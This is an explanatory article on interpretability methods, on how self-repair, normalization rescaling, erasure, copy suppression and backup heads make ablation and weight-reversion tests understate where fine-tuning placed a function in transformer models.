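# Self-repair and compensation in ablation tests of fine-tuned weights

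## How researchers test where fine-tuning put a function

Fine-tuning trains an already trained neural network further to adapt it to a new task or a new way of behaving. For example, a model that cannot tell a favourable film review from a hostile one can be fine-tuned to do so. This training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Researchers want to know which of the changed weights produce the new behaviour, partly to understand what the training did and partly because anyone who wants to edit or remove the behaviour has to know which weights to change. They usually test this by undoing some of the changes and checking whether the behaviour remains.

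Ablation tests can make an important part of a language model look dispensable. When someone disables one part, later parts often change their own output in a way that makes up some of the loss. This is called self-repair. Most of the evidence for it comes from tests that disable whole components of a model. How much it distorts tests on fine-tuned weights is a newer question.

### The parts of a transformer

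Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that much later work has adopted. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

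A layer has two sorts of component. Attention heads, several to a layer, work in parallel and move information from one token's stream to another's. Two of a head's weight matrices (query and key) settle which tokens it draws on, and two more (value and output) settle what it copies across. The MLP layer, short for multilayer perceptron, then processes each token's vector separately. For a single token:

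stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

A head in layer 20 therefore receives layer 5's output only as part of the sum, and any change to the sum changes the input to every later component.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes two steps that follow the last layer of the model it studied. Normalization divides the final vector by the root mean square of its entries, a measure of the vector's overall size, and applies a learned rescaling. A matrix then turns the result into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which a standard function converts into probabilities for the next token. Since the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each component, so we can say that a certain head adds 0.5 to the logit of "Rome". But normalization divides by the size of the whole vector, so removing one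 term rescales all the others.

### Ablating, reverting and grafting

The older way to test a component is ablation, which replaces the component's output during a forward pass (one run of the model on one input) and leaves its weights unchanged. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of inputs. Resample ablation uses its output on another input, usually with the effects averaged over many such swaps. McGrath and colleagues prefer resample ablation because every replacement is an output the component actually produces, whereas zeros are often unlike anything the later layers received in training.

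Activation patching replaces a component's output with one from another input or another model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Replacing a component's output on this prompt with its output on "The Louvre is in" removes the component's role in processing the landmark, but leaves its handling of English and of statements about places mostly unchanged.

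Mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the chosen inputs and keep what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. This precision can be a drawback when studying fine-tuning. If training has taught a model to answer everything in French, the habit is the same on every input, so a mean ablation over the chosen inputs could leave it largely in place and make the component behind it appear uninvolved.

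Fine-tuning offers another kind of test, because there is a "before" to go back to. Write θ₀ for the full list of weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ for the list after it. The weight update is the difference:

Δ = θ₁ − θ₀

To pick out some of the weights, use a binary mask γ, a list of the same length with a 1 at each chosen weight and a 0 everywhere else. Reversion starts from the fine-tuned model and sets the chosen weights back to their old values. Grafting starts from the pretrained model and copies in the new values of the chosen weights. With ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication:

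reverted weights = θ₁ − γ ⊙ Δ

grafted weights = θ₀ + γ ⊙ Δ

Suppose fine-tuning moves a model's three weights from (2, 5, 1) to (2.5, 5, 0), so the update is (0.5, 0, −1). Reverting only the first weight of the fine-tuned model gives (2, 5, 0), which loses the first change and keeps the third. Grafting only the first weight's change onto the original model gives (2.5, 5, 1), which has the first change but not the third. Reverting one set of weights always gives the same model as grafting all the others, so the two methods produce the same family of hybrid models.

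The two ends answer different questions. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, who call grafting "retention", keep them apart in their measures. The cost of a reversion is the accuracy the fine-tuned model loses, and it measures how necessary the chosen changes are. The recovery of a graft is the share of the improvement that comes back:

recovery = (accuracy of graft − accuracy of pretrained model) / (accuracy of fine-tuned model − accuracy of pretrained model)

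Grafting the chosen changes onto the pretrained network measures how far they suffice, given everything that network already does. The result of grafting a change doesn't determine the result of reverting it, or vice versa. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point about activations using OR and AND gates, and it also applies to weights. If either of two changes is enough for the behaviour, grafting one produces it, but reverting one has no effect. If the behaviour needs both changes, reverting either one destroys it, but grafting only one doesn't produce it.

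Reversion is also narrower than ablation. Ablating a head removes everything it does, including anything useful it did before fine-tuning. Reverting the head's weights removes only what fine-tuning changed in it, and the head keeps running with its old weights. However, the fine-tuned layers below it still shape its input, and the old weights were never trained on such input. The reverted model therefore combines old and fine-tuned weights that were never trained together.

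### Direct and total effect

There are at least two ways to measure how much a component matters. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates them with an attention head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. The direct effect is measured by replacing the head's output with an unrelated one while holding every other component, and the normalization, at its original value. The logit falls by about 0.5. The total effect is measured by making the same replacement but letting everything after the head recompute on the altered residual stream. The logit then falls by only 0.2.

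The other 0.3 came from later components, or from the change of scale in the final normalization. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as this gap: −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The gap can also be negative. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, later components would have done worse because they lacked the head's output, which is downstream breakage. Repair and breakage can happen in the same run, and the total effect then shows only their net result.

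McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Early components affect the output mainly by providing input to later ones. Measuring the direct effect means holding the later components fixed, which leaves out this contribution. The total effect includes it, so the direct effect is not a truer measure of importance. A reversion test usually measures the total effect, because researchers edit the weights, run the whole model, and record the score.

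### A localization claim

The best-known claim to have found a fine-tuned skill in a small set of weights comes from Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 100 million weights, separately on thirteen text-classification tasks. For each task, they then searched for a mask γ with only a few ones that minimized the grafted model's error. The search started from the 0.001% of weights that moved furthest in fine-tuning and adjusted the mask by gradient descent for a hundred steps. It changed only the mask, so each weight in the grafted model had either its pretrained or its fine-tuned value.

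In the main experiments, masks covering at most 0.01% of the parameters (fewer than 8,500) recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. On SST-2, a sentiment task, the fine-tuned model scored 92.3% and the graft 92.4%. On QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, the scores were 88.0% and 84.7%. At such small sizes, masks made only of the weights that moved furthest in fine-tuning did much worse than the learned mask, as did random masks. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the remaining weights to zero instead of their pretrained values, even masks that kept 90% of the parameters failed.

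The headline figure is a share of the fine-tuned model's total accuracy, which slightly overstates what the graft recovers, because guessing scores about 50% on QNLI's two-way choice. The fine-tuned model scores 38 points above guessing, and the graft keeps 34.7 of those points, or about 91%, with only a few thousand weights.

A more serious qualification is that the result above comes from models trained with SGD (stochastic gradient descent), the simplest optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). When the same group trained with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight and is the common choice for language models, they found no sparse graft that performed well. They did find sparse grafts after adding an L1 penalty on the summed absolute size of all the changes, which pushes training to leave most weights unchanged. Models that learned several tasks at once under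 AdamW showed localized skills even without the penalty. In their setup, SGD reached similar accuracy to AdamW as long as the embedding layer stayed fixed. So whether a skill is confined to a small set of weights seems to depend on how the model learned it as well as on what the skill is, though the AdamW models may have had small grafts that the search missed.

Panigrahi and colleagues call their region "responsible" for the performance in the sense that grafting it onto the pretrained model nearly restores the score, and retraining only that region from its pretrained values works about as well. This claim of sufficiency leaves open whether other small regions would work equally well, and whether the fine-tuned model would perform worse without this one.

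Counting the changed weights does not establish where fine-tuning put a function either. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers, changes only 5–30% of the parameters, scattered over nearly all the weight matrices. But *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that almost every weight changes in 32-bit precision and that rounding to fewer bits hides most of the changes. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), training a random 1% of the parameters worked as well as training all of them.

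### From a drop in the score to a place in the weights

Suppose someone reverts the changed weights in one region, a layer or a set of heads, and the fine-tuned behaviour vanishes. It is natural to say that the behaviour was there. If nothing happens, it is just as natural to say that it must be somewhere else. Written out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The fine-tuned model shows the behaviour and the pretrained model does not, so the weight update as a whole produces it.
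2. Reverting the region removes what fine-tuning changed there, and changes no other weights.
3. The score falls in step with whatever part of the behaviour goes missing.
4. The rest of the network goes on working as it did before the reversion.
5. Therefore the fall in the score is the region's contribution to the behaviour.

The first premise is easy to check, and where the pretrained model already shows some of the behaviour, researchers can measure from its score instead of from zero. The second is true by construction. People rightly dispute the third, because a model that gets an answer right by a wide margin can lose much of that margin and still get it right, so its accuracy stays the same despite a real loss.

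The fourth premise, that the other components behave exactly as they did before the reversion, usually goes unstated. It is easy to accept because it sounds so much like the second, that a reversion leaves all the other weights unchanged. But components with the same weights need not behave the same way, because every later layer now receives a residual stream that lacks something. Calculating a direct effect makes the fourth premise true by holding all the other outputs fixed. An ordinary reversion test doesn't hold them fixed, and Liao and colleagues note that in their own experiments, computation after the edited weights stays active and can compensate.

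Neuropsychologists have had this problem for much longer. They infer how the healthy mind is organized from what patients can no longer do after an injury. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, observed that such inferences generally assume that the undamaged parts carry on as before, which she called the "locality" assumption. A transformer is also interactive, at least in the relevant sense that its later parts take their input from its earlier ones.

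In language models, the assumption can fail by a wide margin. When McGrath and colleagues ablated entire attention layers in the middle of the model they studied, changes in later layers restored roughly 70% of the logit that the ablation had removed. That figure may not hold for reverting a weight update, which leaves the component running with its old weights and is often a much smaller disturbance.

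## What self-repair is and how large it is

The 70% figure comes from removing whole attention layers in one model, on one kind of prompt. Other experiments have found anything from very little repair to repair of more than the whole loss. The amount of repair does vary, but some of the spread comes from differences in how people measure it.

### The definition

Rushing and Nanda write the gap between total and direct effect as a formula:

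self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the total effect of the ablation on the correct token's logit, and ΔDE is the change in the component's own direct effect.

Removing the head that adds 0.5 to the logit lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3 if the ablation removes the head's entire direct effect. Rushing and Nanda usually assume that it does, because the replacement is the head's output on unrelated text, which adds almost nothing to the logit of the token being measured. If the replacement added 0.1, the direct effect would fall by only 0.4, and self-repair would be 0.2.

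The subtraction isolates the rest of the network because the logit is a sum of contributions. Ablating a head can't alter anything that ran before it. Any part of the change that isn't the head's own must therefore come from later:

self-repair = change in later heads' direct effects + change in later MLP layers' direct effects + effect of the changed normalization

These terms can have opposite signs, so a self-repair of zero may mean that nothing later changed, or that several changes cancelled out. The sign of the total also needs some care, because some heads lower the correct token's logit instead of raising it. Here are the main cases, with invented numbers:

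| Head's direct effect | Change in logit after removal | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | No net change later on |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Repair overshot, and the logit ended up higher than before |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial repair of a head that had lowered the logit |

The last two rows have the same self-repair value but show opposite effects. A negative value counts as downstream breakage only if the head had been raising the logit. In the last row, later components pull the logit back towards its original value, which is ordinary compensation.

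We should expect breakage when we remove a component that mainly supplies information to later ones. Its direct effect is close to zero, so the formula can count almost nothing as repaired, but removing it can still do a lot of damage. If another component supplied the same information instead, that would be compensation in the ordinary sense, but the formula would count it only as less breakage. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their work covers the repair of direct effects and may not apply to a head's other functions. The measurements below therefore mostly concern components that contribute directly to the answer, which tend to be in the middle and late layers.

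### Three heads that seemed dispensable

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) first came across self-repair in *Interpretability in the Wild*, while trying to explain how GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". They scored the model by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

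Wang and colleagues found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that attend to the right name and copy it to the output, and called them name movers. They then knocked out all three at once to check that they hadn't missed any others. They used mean ablation, with averages from sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name to produce but kept the information that a name was due.

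With the three heads removed, the score fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 logits. Wang and colleagues measured direct effects again and found that heads with little influence before now accounted for most of the direct effect. They named the eight with the largest effects backup name movers, though they acknowledge that the cut-off was arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like the original name movers, two copy both names equally, and two track the wrong name in some way.

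The backup heads accounted for only part of the compensation. GPT-2 Small also has two heads that push the right name's logit down. After the knockout, one pushed it down less and the other began to push it up slightly. "Backup" may be a misleading word for the eight heads, since Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that compensating components already oppose the removed signal in the intact model.

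We can't tell from a 5% drop how much self-repair took place without also knowing how much the three heads had contributed directly. The size of the drop also depends on the set-up. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the knockout in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and report a change of 0.28 from an intact score of 2.57, or 11%. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each group separately. If the groups had worked independently, the ratio would have been about 1. Testing each group separately therefore misses nearly half of their combined effect.

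The backups make up for the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than responding to any disturbance of similar size. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far their removal moved the output. For each set, they ranked the remaining heads by how much more removing each one mattered once the set was gone. When the real name movers were removed, the known backups ranked near the top, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the matched sets were removed, the score was 0.40. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports something similar in an image model, where compensation depended on what the removed block had computed and not on the size of the disturbance.

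Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely too heavily on any one part. They did not determine whether the effect would appear on other tasks.

### Whole layers on factual prompts

McGrath and colleagues answered both questions with a model about 60 times as large. It had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, followed the design of DeepMind's Chinchilla models, and was trained without dropout. The model still compensated, so dropout is not necessary for compensation, though it could still have contributed in GPT-2.

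Their prompts were incomplete factual statements from the Counterfact collection, such as one that names a baseball player and stops at "professionally plays the sport of". On each of 1,209 prompts, they ablated every attention layer and every MLP layer in turn, replacing the layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and tracked the logit of the token the intact model had ranked first. After each ablation, they remeasured the direct effect of every other layer and summed the changes in all the later layers. They call this sum the compensatory effect. It is the layer-level counterpart of self-repair, with normalization left out.

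McGrath and colleagues had expected an ablation to cost at least as much as the layer's direct effect, since it removes the direct contribution and may also break something further on. For most layers and prompts it cost less. In one example they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than before, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. (They admit that the name oversells it, because the real loss is only partly made up.)

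To see how general this was, they took each attention layer and fitted a straight line through the 1,209 prompts, with the layer's direct effect on one axis and the compensatory effect on the other. Two numbers come out of such a fit, and they are easy to mix up:

- The slope gives the size of the compensation. A slope of 0.7 means that for every logit the ablation removes directly, later layers put back about 0.7. The slope was below 1 at every layer past the 13th, so compensation fell short of the full loss.
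- The share of variance explained gives its regularity, meaning how well the size of the loss on a prompt predicts the size of the response. This peaked at 92% at layer 23.

At middle layers, about 70% of what was removed is restored, so a layer that contributes 2 logits appears to contribute 0.6. The 92% measures how much of the variance the line explains, not how much of the loss the model recovered. If later layers always restored exactly a tenth of what was removed, the line would explain 100% of the variance, but the repair would still be small.

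Compensation was most regular at layer 23, where almost all of the response came from MLP layers that normally lower the top token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The most dramatic kind of compensation, in which attention layers take over from one another, as in the example with layers 18 and 20, made up a larger part of the response earlier in the network.

This study still covers only one model, and all its prompts ask for a fact. It also removed entire attention layers, which is a drastic change. Smaller removals might have given cleaner results or less repair.

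### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed smaller parts of the model and used much more varied text. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B, an open model, and a million tokens from The Pile, the dataset the Pythia models were trained on. They ablated one head at a time and averaged the results over all the tokens. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the head's direct effect. They found the same in other Pythia models, GPT-2 Small and Medium, and Llama-7B.

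Averaging over all tokens makes the effect look smaller, because most heads are useful on only a small fraction of text. So Rushing and Nanda also looked at the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers showed repair, although heads in the same layer could differ widely. The repair was incomplete on average, so removing a head usually still made the model's predictions worse.

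Self-repair is much less consistent on individual tokens than on average. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of these heads are clearly repaired on average, but the repair ranged from very little on some tokens to far more than the head had contributed on others. When it exceeded the head's contribution, the model did better on that token without the head. A third head often had a sizeable direct effect, but that effect had no clear relation to how much worse the model did when the head was removed. McGrath and colleagues had seen a similar lack of correlation at many layers. Rushing and Nanda had suspected that removing whole layers was too crude, but removing single heads did not produce a clearer relation.

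Rushing and Nanda are wary of summaries like "70% of the direct effect is repaired" because this share is calculated by dividing by the direct effect, which is close to zero on most tokens. If a head adds 0.01 to a logit and a change of 0.2 follows somewhere later, the head's effect counts as 2,000% repaired, and a few tokens like that can dominate the average. Rushing and Nanda therefore keep only the tokens where the head matters most and cap each token's share between 0 and 100%. But capping also changes the average. Two tokens with shares of 300% and −100% average 100% before capping and 50% after.

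The amount of self-repair also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, replacing the output with zeros could raise the correct logit even where the head had been helping. No attention or MLP layer runs after that head, so the increase comes entirely from normalization.

Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that two basic types of head don't seem to be repaired at all: heads that look up the previous token, and induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They speculate that a model may need these functions on nearly every input and so have heads dedicated to them. Nobody seems to have tested this systematically.

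### Model size

Rushing and Nanda found repair in small and large models, but they weren't trying to compare models that had lost the same amount. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison. It returns to the task with the two names, where it is fairly clear which heads produce the answer, and measures exactly the direct contribution removed and the fall in the score. The difference between the two is the repair.

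They began with GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of Wang and colleagues' model, and set the outputs of the heads that retrieve the right name to zero, strongest first. After they removed ten heads, the rest of the network compensated for 0.97 logits, roughly a fifth of the intact score. They continued until the removed heads accounted for more than the entire score. The model still favoured the right name, although subtracting those heads' contributions from the intact score predicts that it would favour the wrong one on average.

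For the comparison across sizes they used six Pythia models, which all saw the same training text in the same order. The ten strongest heads contribute different amounts in different models, so Gupta and colleagues adjusted the ablations until each removed about 0.8 logits, and then measured the results on 2,000 new prompts. The last two columns here follow from the first two by arithmetic:

| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in the score | Repair | Share repaired |
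|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.86 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 1.02 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.78 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 32% |

The three smaller models repaired slightly more than the full loss, so removing helpful heads raised their scores. The three larger ones repaired between a third and a half of the loss. The contrast was similar for smaller removals. When the ablation removed 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M recovered about 0.55 and the 12B model only about 0.12. This is partly because the smaller models suppress the right name more, and an ablation can release that suppression.

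The drop across the Pythia models doesn't establish that self-repair fades away in large models. The shares don't decline smoothly (most of the drop comes between 1.4B and 2.8B), and each size has only one training run. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% in a 7-billion-parameter model, more than twice the share in the Pythia model closest to it in size. They removed different things, on a different task and with a different kind of ablation, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but they suggest that size is only one of several things that affect self-repair.

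A small net repair can also result from larger amounts of repair and damage that partly cancel out. In Pythia-2.8B, removing 0.89 logits of direct contribution lowered the score by 0.48. Gupta and colleagues then repeated the removal while holding a selected group of later heads at their original outputs to stop them from adjusting. The score fell by 1.77, about twice the amount removed, so without those heads' adjustments, changes in the rest of the network lowered the score by almost 0.9 logits more than the removal alone.

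### Early and late layers

A component's position in the network also matters, but the formula is of little use for early layers, which have almost no direct effect. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) studied six tabular models with a method that doesn't need a direct effect. Tabular models are transformers that take in a table with labels on some rows, such as whether a patient has a disease, and predict the labels of the other rows.

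For each layer of each model, Balef and colleagues trained a separate decoder that turns the layer's output into a prediction. They could then skip one layer and measure how good the predictions were at every later layer. This distinguishes redundancy from self-repair, which look the same at the final output. Skipping a redundant layer leaves the predictions unchanged throughout, while if later layers repair the loss, the predictions get worse just after the skipped layer and then recover.

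Across 49 binary classification tasks, the six models often recovered from losing a middle or late layer but generally not from losing an early one, and losing the first usually did the most damage. The pattern was clearest in TabPFN(v2). Losing early layers did less damage to TabICL and LimiX-2M than to the other four. Both process the table more heavily before it reaches the first transformer layer, so that layer probably does less processing that is unique to it.

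This is a looser sense of self-repair than the one in the formula. Balef and colleagues measured how well the predictions ranked the rows, and a ranking can return to normal while the scores behind it are still off. Tabular models also differ from language models in important ways. For example, they depend less on their last layer. Still, the result fits an idea that should hold for both. Later layers can make up for a missing step if they do similar work, but not if everything they do depends on that step.

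### Altered weights

All of these experiments remove a component's output altogether. A reverted component keeps running, so the rest of the network might have nothing to respond to.

The closest evidence comes from another part of Gupta and colleagues' work, on quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. They rounded the weights of ten name-retrieving heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using a deliberately crude method that did more harm than usual. The heads kept working but contributed 1.70 logits less, while the score fell by only 0.54. So the network made up about two thirds of the loss, even though no component was removed.

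With more careful rounding, Pythia-410M compensated for about 45% of the loss and Pythia-12B for about 9%, though the share rose and fell at the sizes in between. Compensation therefore doesn't require complete removal, and it was again weaker in the largest model. Rounding is an imperfect stand-in for reversion, though, because it adds errors largely unrelated to what the model has learned, whereas reversion restores weights that worked well before fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues also left unchanged the heads that suppress the right name, which do part of the repair. Reverting a whole layer might change such heads as well.

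## How later layers compensate for a removed component

A figure like the 70% in the 7-billion-parameter model is the sum of all the changes that followed the ablation. Researchers have found several mechanisms behind such figures, but disagree about whether one explanation could cover most of them. In some of these mechanisms, no later component takes over the removed component's function.

### Normalization

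The simplest mechanism is the final normalization, which can compensate without any later attention head or MLP layer. Just before computing its logits, the model divides the final residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything still in the stream has a larger effect on the logits.

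Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so that no component comes after the head. Let r be the final residual stream and L the direction in it that raises the correct token's logit. In the intact model:

logit = (r · L) / S

Ablating the head changes the stream by ΔH, the replacement output minus the original one, and changes the scale to S′:

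new logit = (r · L) / S′ + (ΔH · L) / S′

The first term is the old logit multiplied by S/S′. The second is the change in the head's direct effect multiplied by the same ratio, because direct effects use the original scale. Subtracting the old logit gives:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term boosts the existing logit, and it can be large because it multiplies the whole logit instead of one head's share. The second term is the loss we would expect, slightly enlarged.

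Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.4 of that, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second subtracts 1.02 × 0.4 = 0.408. The logit falls by about 0.11, so normalization offsets nearly three quarters of the loss. With a ratio of 1.05, the logit would rise by 0.33. That ratio is plausible because Rushing and Nanda note that ablating one head in the last layer can shorten the stream by around 5%.

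This repair depends very little on what the head was doing. Subtracting ΔDE from both sides of the formula gives self-repair as (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE), which in the example is 2% of the remaining logit. Removing a head that wrote an equally long vector unrelated to the correct token would give nearly the same boost.

The boost also goes to rival tokens. Suppose the runner-up has a logit of 14, which the head didn't affect, and the correct token led it by 1 before the ablation. After the ablation, the correct token's logit is 14.89 and the runner-up's is 14.28, so the lead has fallen by 0.39 to 0.61. Normalization has restored only 0.01 of the 0.4 that the head added to the lead. How much of the loss normalization hides therefore depends on whether a researcher records the correct token's logit or its lead over a rival.

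Rescaling probably explains little of the compensation on the two-name task, where the score is the difference between the two names' logits. GPT-2 Small's intact score was 3.56, and rescaling by 2% adds only about 0.07. Rescaling also can't do much to hide a loss from a test that records only accuracy, because dividing every logit by the same number leaves their ranking unchanged, apart from the effect of a constant that some models add afterwards.

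The stream tends to get shorter because components often write in similar directions. Removing a vector that points roughly the same way as the sum shortens the sum, and an unrelated replacement is unlikely to restore the length. The effect should be strongest where the head has a large direct effect, since other components are then probably predicting the same token. Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in Pythia-160M that they chose because it shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, the scale fell 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

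To estimate normalization's share of self-repair more widely, they ablated heads in several models, added up the changes in all later heads and MLP layers, and attributed the rest of the self-repair to normalization. This averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect across many layers. They take this as a sign that the mechanism matters, but warn against reading it as a precise measurement. Because they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%, the average could also be 30% if normalization restored the whole direct effect or more on three tokens in ten and nothing on the others.

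Rushing and Nanda also say that normalization explains up to around 30% of self-repair, which is different from its share of the head's direct effect. If a head contributed 1 logit and the network restored 0.5 logits, including 0.3 from normalization, then normalization would account for 30% of the direct effect but 60% of the repair.

### Erasure

Later components often counteract the output of earlier ones. Suppose an early head adds 1 logit to the correct token, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's −0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda, who give this example in terms of x and −0.7x, call the effect anti-erasure.

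This compensation works only if the neuron responds to the head. If an earlier component drove the head and the neuron separately, removing the head would leave the neuron's −0.7 in place, and the logit would fall by the full 1.

Erasure is easy to confuse with a real replacement, because both can make the total effect of an ablation small. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two toy networks. In both, one component outputs x, which normally equals the network's input u, and a later component adds something to it:

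- In the erasure network, the later component always adds −x. The output is 0 with x in place, and it is still 0 when an ablation sets x to 0.
- In the backup network, the later component adds nothing as long as x equals u, and adds u otherwise. The output is u with or without x.

Ablating x does not change the output of either network. In one, x never had any net influence on the output, while in the other, x supplied the entire output before the ablation and another component supplied it afterward.

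McGrath and colleagues saw erasure in whole MLP layers, which lowered the top token's logit less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda then looked at individual neurons inside the MLP layers. An MLP layer's output is the sum of its thousands of neurons' outputs, so each neuron has its own direct effect.

In one experiment, researchers ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer repaired the most. On most of these tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had been lowering the correct logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct logit, so measuring only its total effect would have hidden this erasure by individual neurons.

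A few neurons account for much of the repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B and looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. On over 40% of them, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. A small number of neurons also stood out in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

But picking the top neurons after the fact makes the repair look more concentrated than it is. Many other neurons change a little, some upwards and some downwards, and these changes largely cancel out. The top neurons' shares can therefore add up to more than the whole layer's repair. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 60% of the neurons hardly respond, while the other 40% change enough to matter when added together. Of the top neurons in Llama-7B, only the first had typically been lowering the logit, so erasure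 may explain less of the repair there than in the smaller models.

The neurons that carry out the repair also change with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Disabling a fixed set of neurons would probably stop the repair on some prompts but leave much of it intact on others.

### Copy suppression

Attention heads can erase too, and for some of them researchers know fairly well what triggers it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. It works in three steps:

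1. Earlier components predict that a word already in the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they favour "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love", because its query depends on the current prediction and matches the key of that word.
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues could see much of this in the weights alone. They used an idealized set-up with one token at a time. For 96% of the vocabulary, when the residual stream predicted a token, the head attended to that same token. For 85%, attending to a token put it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and ran the model on ordinary web text. This preserved 77% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

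Copy suppression produces self-repair when an ablation removes the copying. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", and the layer-10 head then lowers the logit of "Mary", though not by enough to change the answer. Without the name movers, that prediction is weaker, so the head attends less to "Mary" and lowers its logit by less.

This head is one of two in Wang and colleagues' experiment that make the correct name less likely; the other is in layer 11. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how much each later component's contribution changed. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total change. That figure comes from one task in one small model, and it leaves out the effect of normalization because it counts only changes in later components.

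The two heads also compensate for each other. The layer-11 head suppresses a word less when the layer-10 head has already weakened the model's prediction of it. Ablating the layer-10 head removes that earlier suppression, so the layer-11 head suppresses the word more.

Copy suppression also occurs in models other than GPT-2 Small and in text other than sentences with two names. McDougall and colleagues detected it in GPT-2 Medium and, in a weaker form, in Pythia models trained without dropout. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a reproducibility study of how models handle conflicts between learned facts and claims in the prompt, finds that heads which promote the learned fact do so through general copy suppression. If that is right, removing the components that copy the false claim would also reduce how much these heads suppress it.

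### Backup heads and iterative inference

The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small contribute little while the name movers are working, but copy the right name to the output when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues examined the weights that connect the name movers to later heads and found that when a name mover copies a name, suppressing heads attend to that name more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, so the suppressing heads suppress less and the backup heads copy more.

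It is less clear which part of the name movers' output inhibits the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues tested whether it is the prediction itself, meaning the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". They removed this direction from the part of the backup heads' queries that comes from the name movers and the layer-10 suppressing head. This made little difference to most of the backup heads. They conclude that other information in the output must control the backup behaviour, but they didn't identify it.

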